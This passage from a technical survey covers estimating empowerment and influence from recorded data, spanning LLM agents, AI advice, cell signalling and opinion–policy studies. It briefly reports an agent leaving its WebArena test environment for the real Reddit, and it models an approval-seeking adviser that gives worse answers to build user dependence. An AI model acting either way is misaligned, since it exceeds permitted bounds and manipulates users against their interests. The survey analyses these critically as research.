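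The researchers tested EELMA on text versions of two games played by language models. In one, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid with boxes in the way. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. The researchers compared EELMA's estimate of empowerment in each state of the game with a direct calculation. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both methods put the states in the same order.

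The direct calculation, which Song and colleagues call the ground truth, was itself an estimate from the recorded games rather than a derivation from their rules. They counted how often each later state followed each action and computed mutual information from those frequencies. The correlations therefore show that EELMA agrees with an estimate based on counts. Any bias in the records affects both methods and would not lower the correlation.

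The agent's goal is one source of such bias. Each agent was told to reach a particular goal, but the estimator's data did not include the goals. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a corridor and a coin toss decides which end they must reach. The first step reveals the goal, so it gives one bit of information about where the walker will end up. But if someone forced the first step in the wrong direction, the walker would turn round and reach the same end. The first step has no effect on the final position, because the goal determines both. An estimator without data on the goal attributes the effect of the whole walk to the first step, and so does a table of counts.

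A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on this kind of link. It uses effective empowerment to give a lower bound on the human's average reward, assuming that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over the states and the horizon is long. In the proof, the human's present action is informative about the distant future only through the human's goals, which also shape later actions. Similarly, in social records, a vote may predict policy ten years later because lasting preferences also shape all the votes in between. The estimate would then measure the influence of a decade of voting rather than of one vote.

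EELMA's typical error per state, relative to the counts, was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The second error is more than half of the first town's 0.278 bits. EELMA had a clear advantage once a language model had reworded the state descriptions. Counting treats two descriptions of the same position as different states, so its error rose to 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's stayed at 0.048 and 0.127. This is encouraging for records such as legislation, where many different texts can express the same policy.

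The games also show that effective empowerment depends on the agent's skill. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate for the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, although the rules had not changed. The gap between effective empowerment and capacity, which they estimated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, also widened as they added boxes or disks. A fall in a population's effective empowerment could likewise mean that people had become worse at using the influence they have.

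### Why the difference of two lower bounds is not a bound

EELMA's two scores come from maximizing two lower bounds, one for each term on the right of

$$I(A;S'|S) = I(S,A;S') - I(S;S').$$

Suppose the state and action together carry 5.0 bits about the future state and the state alone carries 4.5, so the true difference is 0.5 bits. If the first estimate is 0.2 bits too low and the second is 0.6 bits too low, the estimated difference is 0.9 bits. If the errors are swapped, it is 0.1 bits. The difference between two valid lower bounds can therefore be too high or too low.

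Subtracting the raw scores adds another error, because InfoNCE leaves an unknown offset in them that can differ for every state and action. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the estimate when the candidate lists are finite, but they write that the bias vanishes as the lists grow. The training objective does not guarantee this, because it leaves the offset undetermined at any list length. The assistant's method largely avoids the problem by also training its classifiers to pick the state and action that go with a given outcome, which leaves only one unknown constant per classifier.

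The error was visible when an agent had to find a password on a website and log in with it. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, and typing an invalid one had −0.112 bits. The true average cannot be negative, so the estimate for invalid passwords was at least 0.112 bits too low, which is twice the cautious town's effective empowerment. The estimate is not a lower bound, although Song and colleagues explain such values as a lower bound that happened to fall below zero. The estimates for valid and invalid passwords still differed clearly, and Song and colleagues suggest using this difference to detect agents that gain access to restricted systems.

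### Influence over the wrong outcomes

Song and colleagues also applied EELMA to two harder test environments. One was WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a product. The agents used now-outdated models such as GPT-4o, and the three OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of the tasks, depending on the site. WebArena had no counted empowerment values to compare with, so the researchers compared estimated empowerment with reward. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, though with only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, and the correlation across all 16 combinations of model and site was 0.39.

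One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a fairly high empowerment estimate on the copy of Reddit but did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Its actions led to many different pages, but these were useless for the task.

The other environment, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In the airline tasks, larger versions of the Qwen model had higher estimated empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) and earned more reward. In the shop tasks, where all three versions failed at least 93% of the time, estimated empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller versions generated many invalid commands, and each kind produced a different error message, which gave their actions high mutual information with what happened next.

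The estimates in these cases may still be correct, since an agent that can produce many different error messages does influence which message appears. The problem is the choice of outcome, and it would be just as serious for a society. If a government rejected every petition but sent a different letter for each topic, the estimated influence would be many bits with the government's replies as the outcome and zero with only the resulting policy.

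Empowerment still correlated better with reward than simpler measures of variety alone. Its rank correlation with reward was 0.39 in WebArena and 0.71 in τ-bench, compared with 0.16 and −0.71 for the entropy of the states an agent visited. The τ-bench figures come from only six combinations of model and task.

### Predictable text as a sign of low empowerment

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a cruder estimate, which needs no record of outcomes, to train a coding assistant that suggests the next few words of a program. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the choices, which here are the pieces of text a person writes next, so text that is easy to predict has low effective empowerment. Their method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate the probability of each continuation, and trains the assistant to write the longest one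 whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant fills in the routine parts and stops where the person has a real choice to make.

Low entropy guarantees low effective empowerment, but high entropy doesn't guarantee high effective empowerment, since a town can vote unpredictably while its council ignores every vote. Empower also replaces the entropy, an average over everything the person might have written, with the improbability of the one text in the data, which may not be an upper bound. In a town that votes yes 5% of the time and has a council that always obeys, effective empowerment is 0.286 bits. The estimate from one vote would be 4.3 bits after a yes, but only 0.07 bits after a no.

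Predictability is also a poor measure of potential empowerment. A voter who has supported the same party for forty years is easy to predict, and an assistant that cast her vote for her would take almost no effective empowerment from her, but it would take away her ability to vote differently if she changed her mind. This hardly matters for boilerplate code, because the programmer can delete a bad suggestion.

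Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on 4,138 programming problems, using solutions written by a language model, Gemma-3-27B, in place of human text. Gemma then played the programmer in a simulated test on 554 new problems. It solved 17.6% of them when the assistant was the Empower version of a small Llama model, and 7.0% with the best of the other versions.

They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

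| | Empower | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.015$), but the difference in relevance was not ($p = 0.24$). Empower made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study did not include an equally brief assistant that chose its stopping points differently. It also did not measure how much influence participants had over their programs. As with the Overcooked results, this is much stronger evidence that the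 assistant works than that its estimate of empowerment is accurate.

An assistant that helps one person can reduce the empowerment of others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers estimated effective empowerment over three steps by simulating many continuations. They counted an assistant as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on its abilities and aim.

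Among assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, one that acted on the user's inferred goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of grids, the highest rate, and one that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%, the lowest. The rates also depend on the use of a random assistant as the baseline. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so leaving it there counted as a loss. The researchers could run both the trained and random assistants in the same grid, but a historical record contains only one course of events.

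### Whose choices the records contain

All these estimators treat the recorded action as the agent's own choice. For people who act on AI advice, this assumption can fail. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models an AI system that can only talk, and a person who follows its advice in a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of cases. The rest of the time, the person acts on their own intention. Reliance on the advice grows with use:

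$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. If every message has $\eta = 0.01$ and nothing fades, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 10% of the time after ten rounds and 63% after a hundred. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at 50%.

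In the model, people give more approval to an adviser they rely on. An adviser that maximizes approval may then do best by giving slightly less helpful answers that build dependence. In the paper's example, such an answer has $\eta = 0.01$ and immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units, while full reliance adds one unit in every round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. If reliance resets to zero after 15 rounds, building dependence never benefits the adviser, but it does if the reset comes after 16. With no reset, the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time. If it then always recommended the worse of two options, the person could secure only 53% of the value they could have had alone.

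The paper proves that measuring initial reliance alone cannot establish a limit on the eventual loss that holds however long the relationship lasts. A permanent cap on reliance would limit how much a person could lose from then on, and frequent resets can remove the incentive to build dependence, but neither would undo the changes that earlier advice had already caused.

Suppose a person makes a yes-or-no choice every week. As with the first town's council, the outcome is favourable with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. The person's own intentions are evenly split between yes and no. The advice is also evenly split and is unrelated to those intentions. The table shows the mutual information with the outcome, in bits, that an estimator would give.

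| Share of cases in which the person follows the advice | Recorded action | Person's own intention | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.278 | 0.151 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 75% | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.151 |
| 100% | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |

The recorded action predicts the outcome equally well in every row, even though the adviser makes all the decisions in the last row. Removing confounders would not correct this, because the action does cause the outcome, and so an experiment that set the person's action at random would also give 0.278 bits. The figure is correct for the channel from actions to outcomes, but in the last row the person's own decisions no longer determine the actions.

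Records of the advice would help only partly. At 50% reliance, among cases with the same advice, the action carries 0.212 bits about the outcome, while the person's own intention carries only 0.073. Most of the difference comes from chance in whether the person follows the advice that week. At full reliance, the action always matches the advice, but the records would look the same if the adviser always recommended what the person already intended. Distinguishing a person with no influence from one whose adviser always agrees requires knowing what the person intended before the advice arrived, in cases where the two differed.

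The model is purely theoretical and assumes that reliance grows. It also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans. For example, someone who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead, and then takes a third route, has gained control from the advice.

### Disempowerment patterns in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people use AI advice. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which users handed over their value judgments or personal decisions. It calls this "disempowerment potential" rather than "disempowerment" because a transcript usually does not show what the user really values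 or does afterwards.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of the Opus ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation as mild would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe ratings.

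Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send the chatbot's text unchanged.

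The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message that the chatbot had drafted and wrote "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because a case is only visible if the user notices the problem and returns to the conversation to mention it.

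The week in December is too short to show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues also used conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025. The people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits the assumption that reliance raises approval, but users who like a chatbot more may also be the ones who rely on it.

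None of these rates estimates a capacity. Sharma and colleagues write that their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities". By their definition, a user who lets the chatbot draft a public comment that misstates her views is disempowered, even if she could have written her own. Someone whose government ignores every comment is not, as long as his beliefs are accurate and his actions fit his values. Estimating a capacity would require the probability of each outcome after each choice the user could have made, but the transcripts don't include the alternatives and usually don't include the outcome.

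The rates are shares of conversations, whereas $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice, so the rates do not estimate reliance either. For privacy reasons, the study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether the same person followed the chatbot more often in December than in June.

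## Recovering capacity from unbalanced samples

Some of the best examples of estimating capacity from passively collected data come from cell biology. Proteins in a cell activate one another in known sequences, and the amount of each protein varies naturally from cell to cell. Most cells have similar amounts, so the informative cases are rare. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) develops an estimator for such data.

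### Factual and potential influence

Gao and colleagues distinguish a cause's factual influence from its potential influence. Without confounders, these correspond to effective and potential empowerment. Their example is an imaginary city where very few people smoke, but smoking always causes lung cancer. If 1% of people smoke and nobody else gets lung cancer, smoking has a factual influence of 0.08 bits and a potential influence of one bit.

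They propose five axioms for a measure of potential influence:

- It is zero only when the cause makes no difference to the outcome.
- If a cause works through an intermediate step, its influence on the final outcome is no greater than its influence on that step, or than the step's influence on the outcome.
- The influences of separate channels used side by side add up.
- It depends only on the range of outcome distributions that one can produce by mixing the inputs, and it never falls when that range widens.
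- For a given list of outcomes, it is highest only when one can bring about each of them at will.

Capacity satisfies all five. A simpler measure, the mutual information when every input is equally common, violates the second and fourth. If the first town adds a "blank" option to its ballot and the council treats a blank as a no, the town can do exactly what it could before. Its capacity stays at 0.278 bits, but the simpler measure falls to 0.249 bits. If a party leader then tells the town to vote yes or no, and the town always obeys, the leader's instruction has more influence by the simpler measure (0.278 bits) than the ballot through which it works (0.249 bits).

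The axioms do not single out capacity. Gao and colleagues show that a whole family of related measures, the Rényi capacities, also satisfies them.

### Reweighting the records

The estimator weights each record so that the sample resembles one with a different mix of choices. For example, if a town has records of 1,000 votes, of which 50 are yes, counting each yes as 10 records and each no as 0.53 imitates an even split. If the outcome is also a yes or no, one can count outcomes and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as in an earlier section. The new estimator is for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as spending, where hardly any two records match exactly.

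For a list of separate choices, it works as follows.

1. For each record $i$, find the distance $\rho_i$ to the $k$-th closest outcome among records with the same choice. In practice, $k$ is 4 or 5.
2. Count the other records with the same choice, $n_i$.
3. Add up the weights of all other records, whatever their choice, whose outcomes are closer than $\rho_i$. Call this total $m_i$.
4. Compute the weighted average

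$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\left(\psi(k) + \ln\frac{N}{n_i\,m_i}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$, $N$ is the number of records and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. The result is in nats.

The bracket compares how common nearby outcomes are after this choice with how common they are in the reweighted sample. For one of the town's yes votes, with $k = 4$, three other yes votes and 20 no votes led to spending less than $\rho_i$ away from its own. So $m_i$ is $3 \times 10 + 20 \times 0.53$, or about 40.5, which is 4.05% of the reweighted sample. Among the 49 other yes votes, the estimated share of such outcomes is 7.2%, so this record contributes the logarithm of 7.2/4.05, or 0.82 bits, before weighting.

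To estimate capacity, Gao and colleagues search for the weights that make this average as large as possible. The council described earlier adopts half of the approved proposals and none of the rejected ones, so its best mix has 40% yes votes. Each yes in the sample of 1,000 would then have a weight of 8 and each no a weight of 0.63. The average can have more than one local maximum, although this caused no trouble in their simulations. They prove that the estimate approaches the true capacity as the sample grows, to within an error set by the spacing of the grid of weights, but they don't prove how fast.

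Numerical choices, such as the level of spending that people demand, also need a limit on their variance, like the budget in water-filling. Gao and colleagues take this limit from the sample, which can distort comparisons over time. Suppose policy responds linearly to demand, with normally distributed noise, and the variance of demand is three times that of the noise. The capacity is then one bit. If opinion becomes more uniform and its standard deviation halves, the limit also shrinks and the capacity falls to 0.40 bits, even though the government responds to each demand as before. Using the same limit for both periods would avoid this, but the second estimate would depend heavily on a few extreme years.

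### A test on immune cells

The test data came from *Conditional density-based analysis of T cell signaling in single-cell data* (Krishnaswamy, Spitzer and colleagues, 2014), which measured 11 activated proteins in stimulated immune cells from mice, cell by cell, at different times. The paper used the natural variation between cells to estimate how strongly one protein influenced the next, without setting the amount of any protein.

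DREMI measures how strongly one protein influences another. It estimates the distribution of the second protein at each level of the first, resamples evenly across those levels, and computes mutual information. DREMI correctly identified when this influence peaked in all six cases tested, where the answer was known from earlier biology. Pearson correlation was wrong in two, and a standard estimate of mutual information was wrong in four because most cells had similar amounts of the first protein.

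Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of test on random subsets of the cells, with 100 subsets of each size. With all the cells, DREMI, their equal-shares measure and their capacity estimate all found the correct sequence of peaks. With fewer cells, the capacity estimate succeeded most often and DREMI least often. The paper shows the saving in samples as curves, not as a single number. The test only required finding when influence was greatest, so it does not show that the estimates in bits were accurate.

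Krishnaswamy and colleagues also tested a DREMI-based prediction by intervention. DREMI indicated that the protein ERK influenced another protein, S6, more in T cells that had never been exposed to an antigen than in those that had. The researchers therefore predicted that removing one form of ERK would change S6 activity 50–60% more in the unexposed cells. In mice without that form, the difference was about 50%. This is good evidence that the passive variation reflected real influence, at least for this pair of proteins.

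### Later work

More recent estimates in cell biology often use inputs that the researchers set themselves. Jetka, Nienałtowski and colleagues (2019), in *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses*, describe the typical experiment, which exposes many cells to each of several doses. Their method, SLEMI, uses logistic regression to predict the dose from the response, so it is a decoder like those in the section on variational estimators. In their tests, it was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour method, especially with small samples and with responses made up of many measurements. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), in *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, sent random light pulses to cells engineered to respond to them and found that the ERK pathway could carry at least six bits an hour.

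Pooling data from different individuals can greatly understate each one's capacity. In *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, Andrews and Brent (2025) analysed how yeast cells respond to a mating pheromone. The response of a randomly chosen cell gave a capacity of 1.35 bits, enough to distinguish two or three concentrations. But 91% of the variation in responses came from stable differences between cells. By following each cell over time, they separated these differences from noise and estimated that an average cell had a capacity of 3.14 bits, enough for almost nine concentrations. They did not have a separate response curve for each cell, so they assumed that the average curve applied.

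Pooling the records of many towns could similarly hide more than half of a typical town's influence. Observing the same towns repeatedly would help, and a reference measurement might too. In yeast, dividing each cell's response to pheromone by the level of a protein that does not react to pheromone raised the pooled capacity from 1.35 to 2.01 bits. For towns, one could compare spending on the issue put to a vote with spending on issues not put to a vote.

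Brain recordings are closer to social records, because researchers often observe both input and output without setting either. In *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions*, Jian, Kang and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model of how one brain region's activity depends on another's recent activity. They treat what the model can't explain as noise, then search for the inputs that maximize mutual information. In ten kinds of simulated network, some with hidden common causes, their method identified the true connections better than four others, including Granger causality, a standard test of whether one series helps predict another. However, the method assumes the noise is independent of the inputs, which a hidden common cause would violate.

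### Three assumptions

Gao and colleagues assume that the causal direction is known, that there are no confounders and that the weights are bounded.

Biologists know the order of many signalling pathways from earlier experiments, but public opinion and policy influence each other, and the estimator cannot determine which came first. When Gao and colleagues used their measures to guess the direction of cause and effect in benchmark pairs, the capacity estimate was right 53% of the time and the equal-shares measure 45%, both close to chance. They note that confounding in the benchmark makes direction hard to determine.

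Confounders can arise even in cells, since a large cell tends to contain more of every protein. Social records rarely rule them out, as an earlier section explained, and reweighting makes the resulting error larger. Suppose a crisis occurs in 5% of years, and the town votes yes in those years and no in all others. The council ignores the vote but adopts 80% of proposals in a crisis and 20% otherwise. The true capacity is therefore zero, but the unweighted records give an estimate of 0.056 bits. Reweighting raises the estimate to 0.278 bits because it counts each crisis year ten times.

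If the records include the common cause, one can reweight the samples while holding it fixed. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (Rahimzamani and Kannan, 2017) extends the estimator to do this. While studying gene networks, Rahimzamani and Kannan had noticed that their results got worse as they collected more data, because the later measurements came from cells that had almost stopped changing. When they added up to 20,000 identical records to 1,000 informative ones in a simulation, ordinary conditional mutual information fell towards zero, while the reweighted estimate hardly changed. The reweighted estimate would be useful for a country where opinion is stable for decades and then shifts.

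One version of their measure maximizes over the situation as well as the choice, which makes it unsuitable for empowerment. If a town's voters had one bit of influence in a boom and none in a slump, this version would put all the weight on booms and give one bit, even though voters cannot choose to have a boom. A researcher should keep the observed frequencies of booms and slumps and maximize only over the votes.

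Bounded weights require overlap, meaning that every choice of interest occurs with at least some minimum frequency. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that 1% of 50,000 cells is still 500 cells. But with 80 yearly observations of a country, a choice made 5% of the time appears only four times. Detailed choices are even harder to cover, because 20 yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, most of which would never appear in the records.

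### Fifty yes votes in a thousand

Suppose the council in the town with 1,000 recorded votes adopted 40 of the 50 approved proposals and 190 of the 950 rejected ones. The estimated adoption rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated capacity is 0.278 bits.

The standard error of the adoption rate is $\sqrt{0.16/50} = 0.057$ after a yes and $\sqrt{0.16/950} = 0.013$ after a no. Near these values, raising the first rate by 0.01 raises the capacity by about 0.01 bits, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by the same amount. The standard error of the capacity is therefore approximately

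$$\sqrt{0.057^2 + 0.013^2} = 0.058 \text{ bits}.$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the yes votes. A 95% interval for the adoption rate after a yes vote runs from about 0.67 to 0.89, which corresponds to capacities of 0.17 to 0.38 bits. The data clearly show an association, but they might not reveal a one-third drop in a council's responsiveness.

The table shows how the precision depends on the number of yes votes, if the adoption rates stay the same.

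| Yes votes in 1,000 | Weight of each yes under equal shares | Standard error of capacity (bits) | Evenly split sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.025 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.032 | 640 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.058 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.13 | 40 |

Researchers who control the inputs can avoid this loss by trying each one equally often, as *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* does. With observational social data, they cannot choose how often each input occurs, such as how often a town votes yes.

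Estimating effective empowerment instead would not avoid the problem. Its value is 0.056 bits with a standard error of 0.013, a relative error of about 24%, which is similar to the 21% for capacity. Both estimates depend mostly on the same 50 votes.

### Choices that never occur

Reweighting cannot make up for choices that are missing from the data. If the town had voted no 1,000 times, the search would have only one choice and would return a capacity of zero. A single yes vote would hardly help, because the estimate would then depend heavily on one outcome. It would be 0.62 bits if the council adopted that proposal and 0.11 bits if it did not.

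The records still give bounds. Gao and colleagues note that adding an input can never lower capacity, so the capacity over the choices seen, $C_{\text{seen}}$, is a lower bound on the full capacity. They also note that capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, $|Y|$. If the number of unseen choices, $m$, is known, there is a further upper limit:

$$C_{\text{seen}} \le C \le \min\left\{\log_2 |Y|,\; \log_2\left(2^{C_{\text{seen}}} + m\right)\right\}.$$

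The second limit comes from dividing the choices into seen and unseen groups. An outcome can reveal which group the choice came from, plus at most $C_{\text{seen}}$ bits about a choice in the seen group or $\log_2 m$ bits about one in the unseen group. Maximizing the total information over how probability is split between the groups gives the formula.

Suppose a researcher sorts policies into 16 types and finds a capacity of 0.5 bits for the choices people have made.

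| Choices never made | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3.51 |
| 15 or more | 0.50 | 4.00 |

These bounds assume that the researcher knows the response to every recorded choice exactly. Sampling error would widen them, and confounding could make even the lower bound too high. Knowing the responses can also narrow the range. For the town that never voted yes, the formula allows up to one bit, but the maximum is 0.618 bits, as shown in the first section, because the council is known to adopt 20% of proposals after the town votes no.

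A stronger assumption, that responses vary smoothly with the input, can sometimes substitute for missing observations. Andrews and Brent had data for only five pheromone concentrations, which would have limited the capacity to $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits. They fitted a smooth curve to the average response and used it to predict responses at other concentrations, which allowed them to reach 3.14 bits. A similar curve might predict how a government would respond if public demand for spending fell between two levels already observed. It would be much less reliable for demands far outside the observed range, and it could not predict the response to a victory by a new party with no position on the existing scale.

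## Records of public opinion and policy

For decades, political scientists have compared what people tell pollsters with what governments then do. These comparisons are the largest body of observational data on whether people's wishes change collective outcomes. The researchers did not manipulate people's opinions, so interpreting the results as evidence of influence requires the assumptions described in earlier sections.

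### Eighty years of American states

*Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) tracks public opinion and policy in the American states from 1936 to 2014. Pollsters asked different questions in 1940 and 2010, and legislatures debated different laws, so the study needed common scales. It builds them with item response models, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different tests. The models treat each survey answer or law as a noisy sign of how liberal a state's public or its policy is, and estimate how informative each sign is. Economic and social issues have separate scores. MIT News reports that the study covers 300 issues.

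Caughey and Warshaw then tested whether the public's score predicts later changes in policy. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is

$$\text{policy}_t = \lambda\,\text{policy}_{t-1} + \beta\,\text{opinion}_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ is how much of last year's policy carries over. They found that opinion does predict policy, on economic issues and especially on social ones. But the response is gradual, and large shifts in policy build up from small steps over many years.

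Because policy responds slowly to opinion, an estimate of the public's influence in bits depends on how many years ahead it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A lasting shift in opinion then moves policy 5% of the way in one year, 40% in ten and 79% in thirty. If the standard deviation of opinion is ten times that of the yearly noise in policy, a lasting opinion carries 0.16 bits about policy after one year and 0.89 bits after ten, so a one-year estimate would miss most of the public's influence.

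Party control of state government appears to account for only a fraction of policy's response to public opinion, so much of the response seems to come from officials who adapt while in office. An estimate based only on election winners would therefore miss much of this response. The same problem limits the close-election studies in the next section. Responsiveness grew over the eight decades and was stronger outside the South. Direct democracy and campaign finance rules made no apparent difference.

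Because the model uses earlier opinion to predict later policy, it avoids the simplest kind of reverse influence, in which a new law changes people's minds after it passes. It can't rule out a common cause that affects voters before legislators, such as the decline of a local industry.

### Whose support counts in national policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared several groups' influence on the federal government. Their data cover 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey measured public support for a specific policy change. For each case they estimated support at the 50th income percentile (average citizens) and the 90th (the affluent), and counted the powerful interest groups for and against it. The outcome was whether the government adopted the change within four years.

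Support from average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicts policy adoption when modeled separately. Going from the lowest to the highest support in the data raises the chance of adoption by 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When one model includes all three, these figures become 0.03, 0.76 and 0.56, and only the figure for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

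The model's predictions can serve as the rows of a channel. In the table, one group's support varies while the others' stays neutral. For the affluent, "low" and "high" mean 20% and 80% in favour; for average citizens, a small minority and a large majority in favour; and for interest groups, strong opposition and strong support. The capacities are valid only if the predictions are causal.

| Whose support varies | Adoption rate, low support | Adoption rate, high support | Capacity (bits) |
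|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 0.30 | about 0.30 | about 0 |
| The affluent | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Interest groups | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Even the affluent have less than a quarter of the first town's 0.278 bits, partly because the federal government seldom adopts policy changes. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only 43% of the time. The estimate of zero for average citizens is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.08, so the probability of adoption could rise by as much as 0.19 from the lowest to the highest level of support, which would give about 0.03 bits.

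### Groups that want the same things

Critics have mainly questioned whether these data can separate average citizens from the affluent. The two groups' support correlates at 0.94 across the proposals. Gilens and Page attribute 17% of the shared variation to survey errors that affect both measures. Removing it lowers the correlation to 0.78, and their result depends heavily on this correction.

One can check this from the published figures. Let $r_a$ and $r_e$ be the correlations of each group's support with adoption, and $\rho$ the correlation between the groups. Leaving out interest groups, which are almost uncorrelated with either, the separate weight of average citizens is

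$$\beta_a = \frac{r_a - \rho\, r_e}{1-\rho^2}$$

in units of standard deviations, and swapping $r_a$ and $r_e$ gives the weight of the affluent. Gilens and Page's results imply $r_a = 0.176$ and $r_e = 0.221$.

| Correlation between the groups | Weight of average citizens | Weight of the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (no correction) | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| 0.86 (half the correction) | −0.05 | 0.27 |
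| 0.78 (Gilens and Page) | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The third row matches the published weights. The weight of average citizens crosses zero when the correlation is about 0.80, very close to the value that Gilens and Page used. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, also finds that the results are sensitive to this correction, and considers the correction almost certainly too large. A smaller correction would make the weight negative, as if proposals failed because ordinary people liked them, so it wouldn't help the case for public influence. A negative weight is hard to believe, and suggests that the data can't separate the influence of groups this similar.

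Bashir (2015) tried to show the same weakness by simulation. He gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and the method still returned almost zero in over 20% of trials. But his code kept only about one in twenty simulated datasets, selected to resemble the real data in some respects, and the average estimate in those was only 0.11. Without that filter, and with an outcome on a continuous scale, fewer than 1% of the estimates are near zero. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against the original study.

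Bashir's count of disagreements is more useful. Average citizens and the elite were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the popular summary that the elite almost always wins. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also asked how often the rich win, and what kinds of policies they get, in *When do the Rich Win?* Enns lists their work among studies that found similar responsiveness across income groups.

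The affluent's 53% win rate isn't evidence of equal influence either. Average citizens more often preferred the status quo when the groups disagreed, so a government that rarely changes anything would give them many wins even if it ignored them. The sample is also small, with 185 cases and a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The cases aren't all independent, since at least nine questions in the full dataset concern a single trade agreement, NAFTA. Showing that a 53% win rate was more than luck would take about 1,070 independent disagreements, or more than 120 years of records at the rate in these data.

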